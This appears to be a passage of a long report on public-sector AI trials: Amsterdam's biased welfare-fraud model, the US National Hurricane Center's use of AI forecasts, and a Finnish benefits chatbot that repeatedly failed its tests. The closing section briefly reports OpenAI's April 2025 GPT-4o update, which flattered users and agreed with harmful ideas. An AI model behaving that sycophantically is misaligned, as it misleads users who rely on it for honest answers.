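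Reweighting can remove a bias or create one, depending on whether the original labels were right. If caseworkers had wrongly found fault with migrants' applications in the past, reweighting offsets part of their prejudice, but if the recorded difference between migrants' applications and others was real, it keeps the model from using accurate information. Amsterdam had no independent record of which applications were faulty, so it could not be sure whether it was removing a bias or creating one.

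Ionescu and colleagues studied 3,000 simulated datasets with accurate labels. When a minority had the higher true rate, reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups in the share of cases the model missed. About three-quarters of that narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority, and the rest from missing fewer in the majority. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a team that looked only at accuracy would not have noticed. The simulations concern medical screening, where the harm comes from missing someone. In welfare enforcement, being flagged is itself a burden, so the equivalent danger is that reweighting narrows the gap in wrongful flags by wrongly flagging more people in the group that previously had fewer of them.

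In the retest, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. The model also appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. Other gaps remained. Men were as likely as before to be wrongly flagged, and the difference in false positive rate between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, had widened.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials about this kind of side effect. He wrote that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Each added characteristic leaves fewer people in each group to test, so a team can never check every combination.

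### Results from real applicants

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register of government algorithms, stated before the pilot that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics" and that it judged applications better than staff did.

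The city had announced that the pilot would run from April to July 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, it ran from June to August and covered all incoming applications, nearly 1,600 in total. A flag could now lead to an investigation. An enforcement officer first checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second officer investigated it, and someone from another department made the final decision. Staff also received training on how to avoid relying too heavily on the model.

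The corrected model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these groups most often. The number of investigations rose, and the share that found a real problem barely changed from the caseworkers' level. The model met none of the city's three aims, which were to treat groups fairly, investigate fewer people and outperform caseworkers.

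Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The team may have corrected for a link between nationality and errors that was stronger in the training data than among applicants in 2023. The applicants may also have changed since the first test.

Chance could account for part of the result. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, a 22% gap between the sexes would be statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged at least about 18% of the men. Lighthouse Reports describes the gap by nationality as substantial, so its reversal is probably the more reliable finding.

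### Why the model flagged too many people

The training data helps explain the rise in investigations. More than half of its cases had warranted investigation, because the city built the dataset from people whom staff already suspected. Caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of all applicants. The true share who warranted investigation could be lower, because many of those flags were wrong, or higher, because caseworkers also missed errors.

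The same score means a lower chance that an applicant needs investigation when fewer applicants need it. If half of all applicants need investigation and the scores are accurate, an applicant who scores 0.56 has a 56% chance of needing it. If only 7% need it and nothing else changes, the same score means a chance of about 9%. To flag only applicants who were more likely than not to need investigation, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.93.

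The effect on the number of false positives can be large. The original model caught 44% of the Dutch applicants who needed investigating and wrongly flagged 26% of those who did not. At those rates, if 7% of applicants needed investigating, it would rightly flag 31 of every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 240, so nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong. The pilot can't have gone that badly, since the share of correct flags stayed close to the caseworkers'. But it erred in the same direction, and Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would not necessarily have removed the bias against women and Dutch nationals.

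### Whether the test needed real applicants

Amsterdam's pilot can be cited as evidence that some errors appear only in live use. The city had tested the model for bias, corrected it and consulted experts, but three months of operation still revealed faults that the tests had missed. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city wanted to see whether the model worked and had not assumed it had to. On this reading, the pilot was a success because it led the city to stop using a faulty system before depending on it.

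However, the city could have learned much of what the pilot revealed by testing the model on new applications, without real consequences. It could have run the corrected model on applications from early 2023 and asked experts to re-examine the flagged ones, as it had done in the first test. Such a test would probably have shown the reversal if it came from changes in the applicants or from an excessive correction. The team could also have predicted the excess of flags, because it knew how much more common positive cases were in the training data.

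Live use can reveal some errors that such a test cannot, because an expert who rereads a file cannot demand a bank statement or visit a home. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, says in *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an April 2026 article in the university's magazine, Cursor, that one can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. If so, finding out whether a system discriminates means exposing people to that risk, and in Amsterdam those people were applicants for a minimum income.

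That harm probably affected a modest number of people, but it was real for them. If caseworkers had screened the 1,600 applications and flagged 7%, they would have sent about 110 people for investigation, more than half of them needlessly. The model sent more people than that. Human review before the final decision could prevent a wrongful refusal, but the investigation itself harmed people who had done nothing wrong.

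The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, had also objected in advance. It persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, and then called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. *Citizen panel*, a page on the city's research platform openresearch.amsterdam, later described the Participation Council's input as valuable but did not mention its opposition to the project. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023 and had no vote on it.

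The pilot's design also limited what the city could learn from it. Lighthouse Reports explains that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center account says that a human reviewed the same applications. Both may be true, since the register describes officers checking applications after the model had labelled them, which is a review of the model's output rather than an independent screening. The city therefore had to compare the model's 2023 results with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

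Parallel running, which the US National Hurricane Center used for AI forecasts, would have kept the comparison with caseworkers. It is harder to do in welfare enforcement, because when only the model flags a person, someone must examine that person's application to find out whether the model was right. Amsterdam could have combined parallel running with expert checks that had no consequences for applicants. Or it could have randomly assigned half the applications to the model and half to caseworkers. That would have allowed a direct comparison and exposed only half as many people to the model, but it would also have halved the already small sample on which the city judged the model's bias.

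### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to end the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed "enormous bias". De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. He conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate.

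That standard is hard for any system to meet. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of applicants and treated men and women exactly alike, the city would still have needed about 8,700 applications to rule out a gap of 10% between them. Another year at the pilot's pace would have brought the total to about 8,000, which might have been nearly enough to rule out such a gap between men and women, but not between smaller groups. Each change to the model would also have restarted the count.

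The process remained unfair after the pilot stopped, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing process discriminated, adding that her group had always said so. As of June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its caseworkers.

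Chen's question would matter more if the model had been better than the caseworkers. In the pilot it erred against the same groups, led to more investigations and was no better at finding errors. When the city stopped, it lost no demonstrated benefit, but it did lose the chance to find out whether a higher threshold would have made the model useful. The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and was projected to save €2.4 million a year if the model worked. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person.

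The city remained open to using algorithms in general. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), an October reply to the regional audit office, the city executive called a ban undesirable and argued that well-designed algorithms can be less biased than caseworkers. It accepted the auditors' recommendation to discuss with the council how certain the city should be that an algorithm is free of bias, and promised that high-risk algorithms would come to the executive for approval. But Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who had worked on Smart Check, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI again for welfare applications.

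Amnesty International (2023) argued that experience had shown that it is almost impossible to develop algorithmic systems free of bias or discrimination. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* left open whether better methods could have saved the project or whether some uses of AI are incompatible with human rights.

In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) explains why statistical tests could not have settled the matter. Under Dutch law, a rule that disadvantages a protected group may be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is suitable, proportionate and necessary. A fairness measure can show the size of a gap but not whether the aim justifies it. Weerts told Cursor that she thinks a properly built system could be acceptable in some cases, but she doubts that it is worth the cost of the experts and upkeep it needs.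 She suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place.

De Zwart proposed using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model could have the same error rates and gaps between groups as Smart Check, but a false positive would lead to an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation.

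## AI hurricane forecasts at the US National Hurricane Center

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues hurricane forecasts and warnings for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, kept its older forecasting models running when it began using AI models in late June 2025. Researchers already knew that earlier AI models badly misjudged the strength of storms. But unlike Amsterdam's pilot, which performed worse than caseworkers, the best of the new models, from Google DeepMind, has predicted storm tracks more accurately than the center's own forecasters at most time ranges for two seasons in a row.

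### How forecasters combine models

Every six hours while a storm is active, an NHC forecaster predicts its position and maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. As Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, the forecaster draws on several kinds of model. Dynamical models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers, while statistical models rely on how past storms behaved. Consensus aids combine the results of other models. One of the best, HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and adjusts for that model's usual bias.

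Combining models helps because their errors partly cancel out. If two unbiased models have errors of the same typical size, with correlation r, the typical error of their average is √((1 + r)/2) times that of either model. Averaging removes about 5% of the error at a correlation of 0.8 and about 23% at 0.2. Adding a model that errs in different ways from the others therefore improves the average more than adding another of the same kind. AI models learn patterns from decades of weather records instead of solving equations, and their errors differ in type from those of physics-based models, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*.

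The AI models are also fast. DeepMind's model produces a 15-day forecast in about a minute, so it can run many scenarios for the same storm. It ran 50 at a time in 2025 and up to 1,000 in 2026. Larger sets are more likely to include rare events. If a storm has a 1% chance of suddenly strengthening, a set of 50 scenarios will miss that possibility about 60% of the time, while a set of 1,000 will almost certainly include it.

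A consensus can also use a faulty model. If a model's wind forecasts are consistently 15 knots too low, forecasters can add 15 knots, even if nobody knows why the forecasts are low. They need only enough past forecasts to measure the error and some assurance that it is stable.

### Weaknesses known when use began

In *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, DeMaria and colleagues (2024) scored four AI models on the storms of May to November 2023, using the center's own method. The models' track errors were comparable to those of the best operational models. The clearest warning was that their wind speed errors were larger than those of a simple formula based on climate averages and the storm's current state. One known cause was that the models learned from weather maps too coarse to show the strongest winds near a storm's center.

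Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (12 June 2025) acknowledged that earlier AI models had struggled to forecast storm strength. DeepMind had designed its new model to avoid this problem by also training it on records of nearly 5,000 past storms. It reported that the model had a lower average wind error than a leading physics-based hurricane model on storms from 2023 and 2024. The company called the model experimental and still under development, but named no specific weakness in forecasting strength, rapid intensification (a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots within 24 hours) or unusual storms.

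The public record therefore shows a known fault in earlier models and limited experience with the new one, but not that the center adopted the new model despite a known, unresolved fault in it. Michigan Public (2025) also describes models like DeepMind's as relying on history rather than physics. Such a model could make errors on a storm unlike any in the records, although this was a plausible risk rather than a measured error pattern.

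For about the first three months of use, forecasters worked with a faulty version of the software that turned the model's output into a storm track. The track sometimes jumped, and the software blurred estimates of how far strong winds extended. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, a DeepMind paper published in Nature in August 2026 (Alet, Andersson and colleagues), reports that an upgrade on 25 September 2025 brought noticeable gains in forecasts of storm strength and very large gains in forecasts of storm size.

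According to Hogsett, the center tested the AI tools with its partners before using any for operational decisions, then let forecasters learn the tools' strengths and weaknesses during the season. Forecasters treated the AI output as one guide among many. Hogsett mentions no rule about how far to discount an AI forecast in particular conditions, such as rapid intensification, so the center appears to have left that to each forecaster's judgement.

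### Two seasons of scores

After each season, the center compares every forecast with the path and strength that its analysts reconstruct from all the observations. The table gives average errors for 2025, with track errors converted from nautical miles to kilometres. It covers only forecasts for which all the models compared were available.

| Average error, 2025 | Official forecast | DeepMind model | HCCA consensus |
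|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 2 days ahead | 91 km | 77 km | 97 km |
| Atlantic track, 3 days | 151 km | 123 km | 162 km |
| Atlantic track, 5 days | 312 km | 321 km | 301 km |
| Eastern Pacific track, 2 days | 76 km | 72 km | 80 km |
| Eastern Pacific track, 3 days | 97 km | 84 km | 106 km |
| Eastern Pacific track, 5 days | 207 km | 162 km | 225 km |
| Atlantic wind, 3 days | 14.6 knots | 14.6 knots | 17.7 knots |
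| Atlantic wind, 5 days | 20.4 knots | 21.9 knots | 21.3 knots |
| Eastern Pacific wind, 3 days | 10.5 knots | 12.9 knots | 11.3 knots |
| Eastern Pacific wind, 5 days | 14.2 knots | 16.7 knots | 14.1 knots |

The AI model was clearly better than the forecasters at predicting most storm tracks, but no better at predicting storm strength. The three-day Atlantic figures are based on about 100 forecasts, but these come from at most 11 storms, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to share the same error, so the sample is effectively smaller than it looks.

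In the Nature paper, which covers more storms, the model's three-day forecasts for 2023 and 2024 were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. For tracks, Alet and colleagues measured a 27-hour gain in lead time over the leading European physics-based system, which had taken a decade to gain about 22 hours. One of the journal's referees objected, in *Peer Review File Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), that the first draft "glossed over" the model's limitations. The referee also pointed out that scoring only the storms that every model predicts favours cautious systems, which may miss many storms but do well on the few they predict.

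DeepMind's model kept its lead in forecasting storm tracks in 2026. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist who once advised the center, reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that up to 6 September the model's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as accurate as the official ones. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October older models at first predicted Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

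### When the AI models did badly

The worst failure was in another AI model that NHC had also been evaluating, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Its track forecasts in 2025 were excellent, but Lowry called its forecasts of storm strength "a total flop" in Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). DeMaria and colleagues had found the same weakness in the earlier models. In August 2026 the European developers introduced a correction that cut the error to a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 season. The correction applies only to the model's single forecast, not to the sets of scenarios that forecasters prefer.

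DeepMind's general weather models, which lack the special training on storm records, have a milder form of the same problem. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that these models underestimated the winds of the 2025 storms even after further training on operational data.

The hurricane model's forecasts can be erratic. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, the model's predicted track jumped back and forth before settling on an eastward shift. The model still had the lowest average track error of any for that storm. But James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who scores the models, thought the official forecast had shifted to the right track sooner, and its steadier changes were easier to act on. Officials who start an evacuation because of one forecast and cancel it six hours later lose time and public trust. Dan Brown, who heads the center's forecasting operations,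 told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

### Why early use was safe

The center never depended on the AI model alone. Strict parallel running ended once the AI output began to influence the official forecast, but the older models kept producing their own forecasts. The center recorded each model's forecasts separately, so it could still compare them. If the AI model had failed, forecasters could have ignored it at the next forecast without rebuilding anything.

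Forecasters also learned quickly whether the model's forecasts were right. A three-day forecast can be checked three days later, and the forecast doesn't affect the storm's path. Franklin had scores for Hurricane Erin by 25 August 2025, as Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) reported the next day. A preliminary review followed as the season ended, and the full verification came in March 2026. The center added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids only after that first season.

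The scoring is public. Under its agreement with Google, NOAA, the National Hurricane Center's parent agency, routinely evaluates the company's models and shares the results. Outsiders can repeat much of the work, because DeepMind publishes its past forecasts and the center publishes its official forecast errors back to 1970 on its *Forecast Verification* page. This matters because Franklin and some of the center's staff who score the model are co-authors of the Nature paper, which might raise doubts about their independence.

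Finally, the reviewers had information that the model lacked. Brown notes that an algorithm does not use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. Forecasters were also used to models that predicted some things better than others. The older, physics-based European model had little or no skill in forecasting storm strength in 2025, yet they valued its track forecasts.

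This safeguard reduced accuracy. Although forecasters could see the AI track before issuing their own, theirs was still less accurate on average at most time ranges. Unlike the caseworkers in Los Angeles, who relied too heavily on their chatbot, the forecasters may have relied on the model too little. Some of this loss was deliberate, because the center accepts slightly larger errors in return for steadier forecasts.

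### What waiting would have cost

The 2025 scores give a rough estimate of how waiting a year to use AI would have affected the official track forecasts. Without AI, those forecasts would probably have been about as accurate as the HCCA consensus, because the two had similar accuracy over 2023–25 and HCCA did not yet include DeepMind's model. At two and three days, HCCA's errors were 5% to 9% larger than the official ones, so waiting would have made the official errors that much larger if AI accounted for the whole difference. DeMaria and colleagues found a similar effect for the storms of 2023, where adding the earlier AI models cut the consensus track error by up to 11% at longer ranges.

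In the Atlantic, the margin at two days was about 6 km. The center issues watches about 48 hours before dangerous winds arrive, so for an average storm, a year's delay would have shifted the predicted position at that stage by only a few kilometres. If forecasters had followed the AI model completely, they would have given up a gain of about 20 km by waiting.

Average errors don't show how well forecasts performed in the storms that matter most. In October 2025 Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica after reaching Category 5, the highest on the scale. Hogsett says the AI models settled very early on its likely track and strength, and Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) credits the company's model with helping the center warn in advance. Four days before landfall, the official track was off by only about 20 km, according to NOAA's slides on the storm. Nobody knows what the forecasters would have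 predicted without AI. They were already good at predicting tracks and had set accuracy records at every time range in 2024 (Cangialosi and Martinez, *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*, 2025). They were less reliable at predicting sudden strengthening. In June 2025, shortly before operational use of AI began, they underestimated how much Hurricane Erick would intensify before it hit southern Mexico.

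Google DeepMind estimates that tropical cyclones have caused more than 700,000 deaths and $1.4 trillion in losses worldwide over 50 years, or about 14,000 deaths and $28 billion a year. If better forecasts prevented just 1% of that harm, each year of delay would mean about 140 more deaths and $280 million more in losses. The 1% is only an assumption, and the center covers only two of the world's storm regions, but the calculation shows how a small improvement can justify early use when storms cause this much harm.

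One more season of strict parallel running would have given the center the same scores and done modest harm on average. Waiting for complete solutions, a standard the older models have never met either, would have done far more harm because the wait might never end. In November 2026, the models' forecasts still jumped between runs, and DeepMind could not fully explain how its model forecasts storm strength so well from such coarse data.

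### Decisions about people

The argument that delay forgoes benefits depends on knowing the benefits, and the center could measure them by comparing forecasts with each storm's actual path. Many decisions about people can't be checked this way, because the decision itself determines what the agency later learns. If an official wrongly refuses asylum, the agency may never find out what happened to the claimant, and if a fraud screen misses a false claim, nobody investigates it. Without independent evidence of the right answer, an agency can't measure its tool's accuracy, correct a stable bias as HCCA does, or show that delay would do more harm than use.

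But people can sometimes check a tool's output even when they can't check the decision it informed. Nobody may ever know whether an asylum claimant would have been persecuted, but specialists can compare a summary with the interview transcript to see whether it left something out. Caseworkers took roughly 72 minutes to review a transcript without AI, and at that rate specialists could check a random sample of 500 summaries in about 600 hours. If the Home Office had been willing to pay for these checks, it could have had something close to the hurricane center's feedback, published every few months.

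A bad hurricane forecast can kill people, but forecasters can average it with other models' forecasts and replace it six hours later. A caseworker, by contrast, usually has one AI output for each claimant and decides once. If the tool is wrong about a certain kind of claimant, its accuracy for everyone else doesn't help that person. The referee raised the risk that hurricane models could also fail particular groups, such as people living around oceans with poorer storm records. Alet and colleagues mapped the model's advantage over older ones and found no clear dependence on ocean region. They could do this because they knew where every storm had been, whereas an agency often doesn't record the attribute that its tool's errors correlate with.

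The people who can be harmed by a bad hurricane forecast are also the people who gain from a better one. In fraud screening, by contrast, the public gets the savings while wrongly flagged applicants go through the investigations. An average improvement is a weaker reason to use a system early when the people harmed by its errors get little of the benefit.

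## A Finnish benefits tool that kept failing its tests

Unlike the US National Hurricane Center, which had good scores to justify its use of AI, a Finnish public organisation had poor results for a tool meant to help its benefits staff. The organisation still followed each disappointing round of tests with another. In *AI innovation at the boundaries*, Choroszewicz and Rannisto (2026) followed the project for nearly a year and a half and identified nine arguments that kept it going.

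### What the tool was for

The organisation's claims specialists work from guidance that is spread across many documents and changes often. Devdiscourse's *When AI doesn't work, why do governments still deploy it?* (2026), a news site's summary of the study, describes the tool as a chatbot that combines a database of internal documents, a search engine, and a language model that writes an answer with links to the relevant guidelines. Like the Home Office's policy search tool, it was meant to do the searching for staff and leave the decision to them.

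The tool fell short on accuracy, precision and consistency. Devdiscourse reports five main rounds of experiments, in which the tool missed relevant information and sometimes appeared to make things up. The researchers studied how the team argued, and their summaries don't include error rates.

Benefits tools need to be consistent because claimants in the same circumstances should get the same decision. Suppose a tool answers 85% of questions correctly. If it always gets the same questions right, two specialists who ask the same question will both get a right answer or both get a wrong one. If each answer instead has an independent 85% chance of being right, one specialist will get a right answer and the other a wrong one about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15). Testers can't distinguish these two cases if they ask each question only once.

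### Nine arguments for going on

Five of the nine arguments were about the tool itself: efficiency, cost savings, employee well-being, fairness to citizens, and how much people wanted it. The other four were about the process of innovation and the ideology behind it. The arguments differed in how easily a test could refute them.

| Group | Example | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | It will make decisions faster and more consistent | A comparison of specialists with and without the tool |
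| The process | Quick, bold experiments are a good way to work, even if some fail | Scores that do not improve from round to round |
| The wider ideology | Generative AI is inevitable, so public bodies must adopt it to stay relevant | No test of this particular tool |

Choroszewicz and Rannisto explain in *Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum* (2026), their own summary of the study, that the team promised faster work, less mental strain for specialists and fairer outcomes for citizens. Of the arguments about the tool, these three were especially persuasive together, and the combination appealed to many different groups in a Nordic welfare state.

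These three reasons all depend on the tool being right. A specialist who has to check every answer against the guidelines saves little time and has one more thing to worry about, and a tool that answers the same question differently on different days does not make decisions fairer. Once tests showed that its answers were unreliable, all three reasons were in doubt.

The researchers also found that the team often treated demand for the tool as a sign of its value. Demand is poor evidence of accuracy, because the caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment could hardly tell a good chatbot from a bad one, and specialists who spend hours searching for guidance will want something better.

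Political expectations in Finland make it harder to admit that a tool does not work. Demokraatti's *Tutkija kansliapäällikön tekoäly-hallintohaaveista* (2026) reports that Juha Majanen, the top civil servant at the finance ministry, wants the public sector to run on AI by 2031, and that the ministry expects productivity gains of at least 20%. Teemu Roos, a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki, questioned the figure because studies have typically found gains of a few per cent. Finér (2026), in *Raportti*, presents research on three Nordic agencies where automation made routine work more efficient but brought no quick savings. All this came after the fieldwork, but Choroszewicz and Rannisto describe similar political pressure and enthusiasm around the project they watched.

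### Failures described as learning

The team treated each failure as an expected step in learning about a new technology. By doing so, it "maintained innovation momentum", Rannisto says in the University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration*.

A failed test may show a team that one kind of document causes most of the errors, or that the whole approach is unlikely to work. But a test helps an official decide only if some possible result would change the decision. If good and bad results both lead to another round, the official could have made the same decision without testing.

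Nobody could easily explain why the tool failed, and Choroszewicz and Rannisto think this also made it hard to identify a decisive reason to stop. But an organisation can stop using or developing a tool simply because its error rate is too high. It only has to find the cause of the errors if it wants to repair the tool.

The team also expected outside improvements in language models to solve the problem. According to the researchers, this "proved wrong several times". They don't say why, but one possible reason is that such tools also rely on a search engine to find the right passage. If, for example, the search engine finds it for 80% of questions, and the language model answers correctly from the right passage 90% of the time, about 72% of answers will be correct. Even a perfect language model would raise that only to about 80%, because it would still get the wrong passage for one question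 in five.

Testers can find the faulty part by checking the retrieved passages separately from the answers. If the search is failing, the organisation might do better to reorganise its guidance, which would help specialists even if the chatbot never worked. The researchers found that the team's arguments left little room for considering any alternative, including a pause.

### From the tool to its users

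As the promises proved hard to meet, the team shifted its explanation for the failures from the tool's answers to the people and organisation around it. It cited staff training, how specialists wrote their questions, document formats, work routines and the organisation's "AI readiness". According to Devdiscourse, specialists sometimes came across in these discussions as resistant or lacking digital skills. They were also best placed to recognise a wrong answer about benefits, so discounting their criticism removed some of the best evidence about the tool.

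Some of these explanations may have been correct. *Julkisen hallinnon generatiivisen tekoälyn kehitysprojektien kartoituskyselyn tulokset* (Yamaguchi, 2025), a survey of generative AI projects across Finnish public bodies, found that language models sometimes failed to retrieve the right information because of the format and readability of the original documents. Poorly worded questions can also cause errors.

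An organisation can test such explanations by having the developers reword the specialists' questions and put them to the tool. If the answers are still wrong, the specialists' wording was not the main problem. If the answers are much better, the organisation can train a randomly chosen half of the specialists and see whether they then get answers as good as the developers did. Until they do, the official should judge the tool by how well it works for the staff who will use it.

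GOV.UK Chat, a British chatbot that answers the public's questions from government guidance, had a similar problem. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that some people in a pilot got no answer because of how they had phrased their questions. The developers made the chatbot ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

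Blaming users matters more once a tool is in operational use. At Sweden's employment service, Finér reports, officials formally decide which jobseekers get more personal support, but they must give separate reasons for departing from a machine-learning system's recommendation. Johannes Mikkonen, an expert at the think tank that did the research, warns that such systems can narrow employees' discretion while leaving them responsible for the decision. Finnish claims specialists could be in a similar position if managers blamed each wrong answer on the way the specialist asked the question.

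### The case for trying again

The Finnish team could reply that software normally improves through repeated trial and failure. GOV.UK Chat is good evidence for this. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that, in a private pilot with 1,000 invited users, the chatbot's answers "did not reach the highest level of accuracy demanded" for a government website. The chatbot also presented some false information as fact, and some users trusted it too readily because of the government's name.

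The developers then set six criteria, including factual accuracy, completeness and reliability. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that each new version had to improve on at least one of them without getting worse on the others. The team set these measures before testing changes and was willing to abandon what did not work. Over successive versions, the accuracy score rose from 76% to 90%. The Government Digital Service credits both its own data scientists and better language models, so the hope that failed in Finland was partly fulfilled in Britain. It opened the chatbot to users of the government's app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, according to its *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026), and announced it in May.

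In January 2024, the two teams talked about their projects in much the same way. The British developers also wrote of "innovating and learning" after a disappointing trial. The clearest difference is that the British team could later cite a measured improvement.

But even the British posts give no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether 90% was the developers' target or simply the score they had reached when they wanted to launch. The assessors were strict and often marked answers inaccurate for covering only part of the question, so 90% may have been good enough for a tool that sends people to official pages to check.

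Some organisations do stop AI projects. *AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, 2025) reports that Britain's benefits ministry had dropped at least six AI prototypes. One of them, A-cubed, was meant to give job centre staff quick access to advice, much like the Finnish tool. The ministry had cited it as an example of AI's potential only two months earlier. A government spokesperson said such projects are deliberately short and that officials can later use what they learn. This is the same appeal to learning, but here it accompanied a decision to stop. Toth does not say whether poor test results were the reason.

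### Setting a pass mark and a stopping date

An organisation can tell real iteration from excuses by writing down, before the first test, what score the tool must reach and by when. If the tool has not reached that score by the deadline, the project ends unless someone outside the team approves an extension and records the reasons. The Home Office's advice to address its asylum tool's limitations before full rollout included no such score.

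A pass mark alone is a weak safeguard if the team can retest the tool as often as it likes. Suppose a tool that is right 85% of the time must answer at least 90 of 100 questions correctly. It has about a 10% chance of passing any one round by luck. If it takes five rounds, each with new questions, and never improves, its chance of passing at least once is about 41% (1 − 0.9^5). With 400 questions per round and the same 90% pass mark, that chance falls below 2%, while a tool that is 93% accurate will still pass nearly every time.

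The questions have to be new in each round. Otherwise developers can correct just the answers that failed, and the score will rise even if the tool is no better at anything else. The GOV.UK Chat team avoided fixes aimed at specific questions because its tool has to cover hundreds of thousands of pages.

*Generatiivisen tekoälyn kehitysprojektit julkisessa hallinnossa* (2025), a set of slides on the Finnish survey, lists setting an acceptable margin of error among the common challenges. A reasonable place to start is to compare the tool with the existing process. The organisation could give specialists a set of questions, have half the specialists use the tool while the others search the guidance as usual, and require the tool users to be at least as accurate and clearly faster. It should also ask the tool some questions several times to test its consistency.

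The organisation should choose its measures in advance too, because the same result can look good or bad depending on the measure. At Norway's welfare agency, one employee could once handle more than a hundred sickness benefit cases a day. After the agency automated the easy cases, the number fell to under ten because employees were handling only the difficult ones. Automation would look like a failure if judged by cases per employee.

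A stopping date can end a project just before a better model would have made it work. GOV.UK Chat took more than two years to get from its first trial to general release, and a strict one-year limit would probably have ended it. But if an organisation keeps the pass mark and a stock of unused test questions after ending a project, a few people can try each important new model in a few days and restart the project if one passes. Meanwhile, the organisation does not have to keep a full team at work or tell staff that the tool is nearly ready.

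Small experiments have less need for a formal stopping rule. Among the projects in Yamaguchi's survey that reported a budget, most cost under €50,000, and a rule could take more effort than letting a cheap trial run for another month. The case for a rule is stronger when a project takes up much of the specialists' time or when managers begin to plan around the tool.

### How far the case reaches

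The study covers one project in one organisation, so it can't show how common such persistence is, and the researchers had no similar, abandoned project to compare it with. They watched people make arguments and saw the project continue, so the arguments plausibly helped. Managers might still have continued without them, perhaps because another round was cheap or because they sincerely expected better models.

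The technical problem was common. Yamaguchi received 89 answers to a survey question about hallucination, meaning false content that a language model presents as fact. Forty-four respondents had seen it in their projects, 12 had not and 33 did not yet know. The usual remedy was to have a person check the output and to warn users. Yamaguchi did not ask how many projects had continued after failing their tests.

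The tool also used early language models. When Choroszewicz and Rannisto (2024) presented *Boundary work and justification practices around GenAI in the Finnish public sector* in July 2024, they already described a year of observation and interviews, so much of the testing probably took place in 2023 and 2024. A team building the same tool today would start with far better models but would still have to search the same scattered guidance.

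The Devdiscourse article reports that the tool had enough support to reach the pilot stage with its technical problems unresolved. Despite the headline, it does not say that the organisation generally deployed the tool. The case is therefore stronger evidence about why organisations keep testing a faulty tool than about why they approve one for real decisions. In the Finnish finance ministry's terminology, a pilot ends with a decision on whether to adopt the system. There appears to be no public record of the organisation's decision, but the researchers may yet report it, since Aalto University lists the wider research project as running until August 2027.

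## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 and release decisions at AI companies

The Finnish team kept working on a tool that failed its tests. By contrast, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, did well in tests, but some expert testers felt that something was wrong with it. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it four days later because it flattered users and agreed with harmful ideas, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy.

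### How training came to reward flattery

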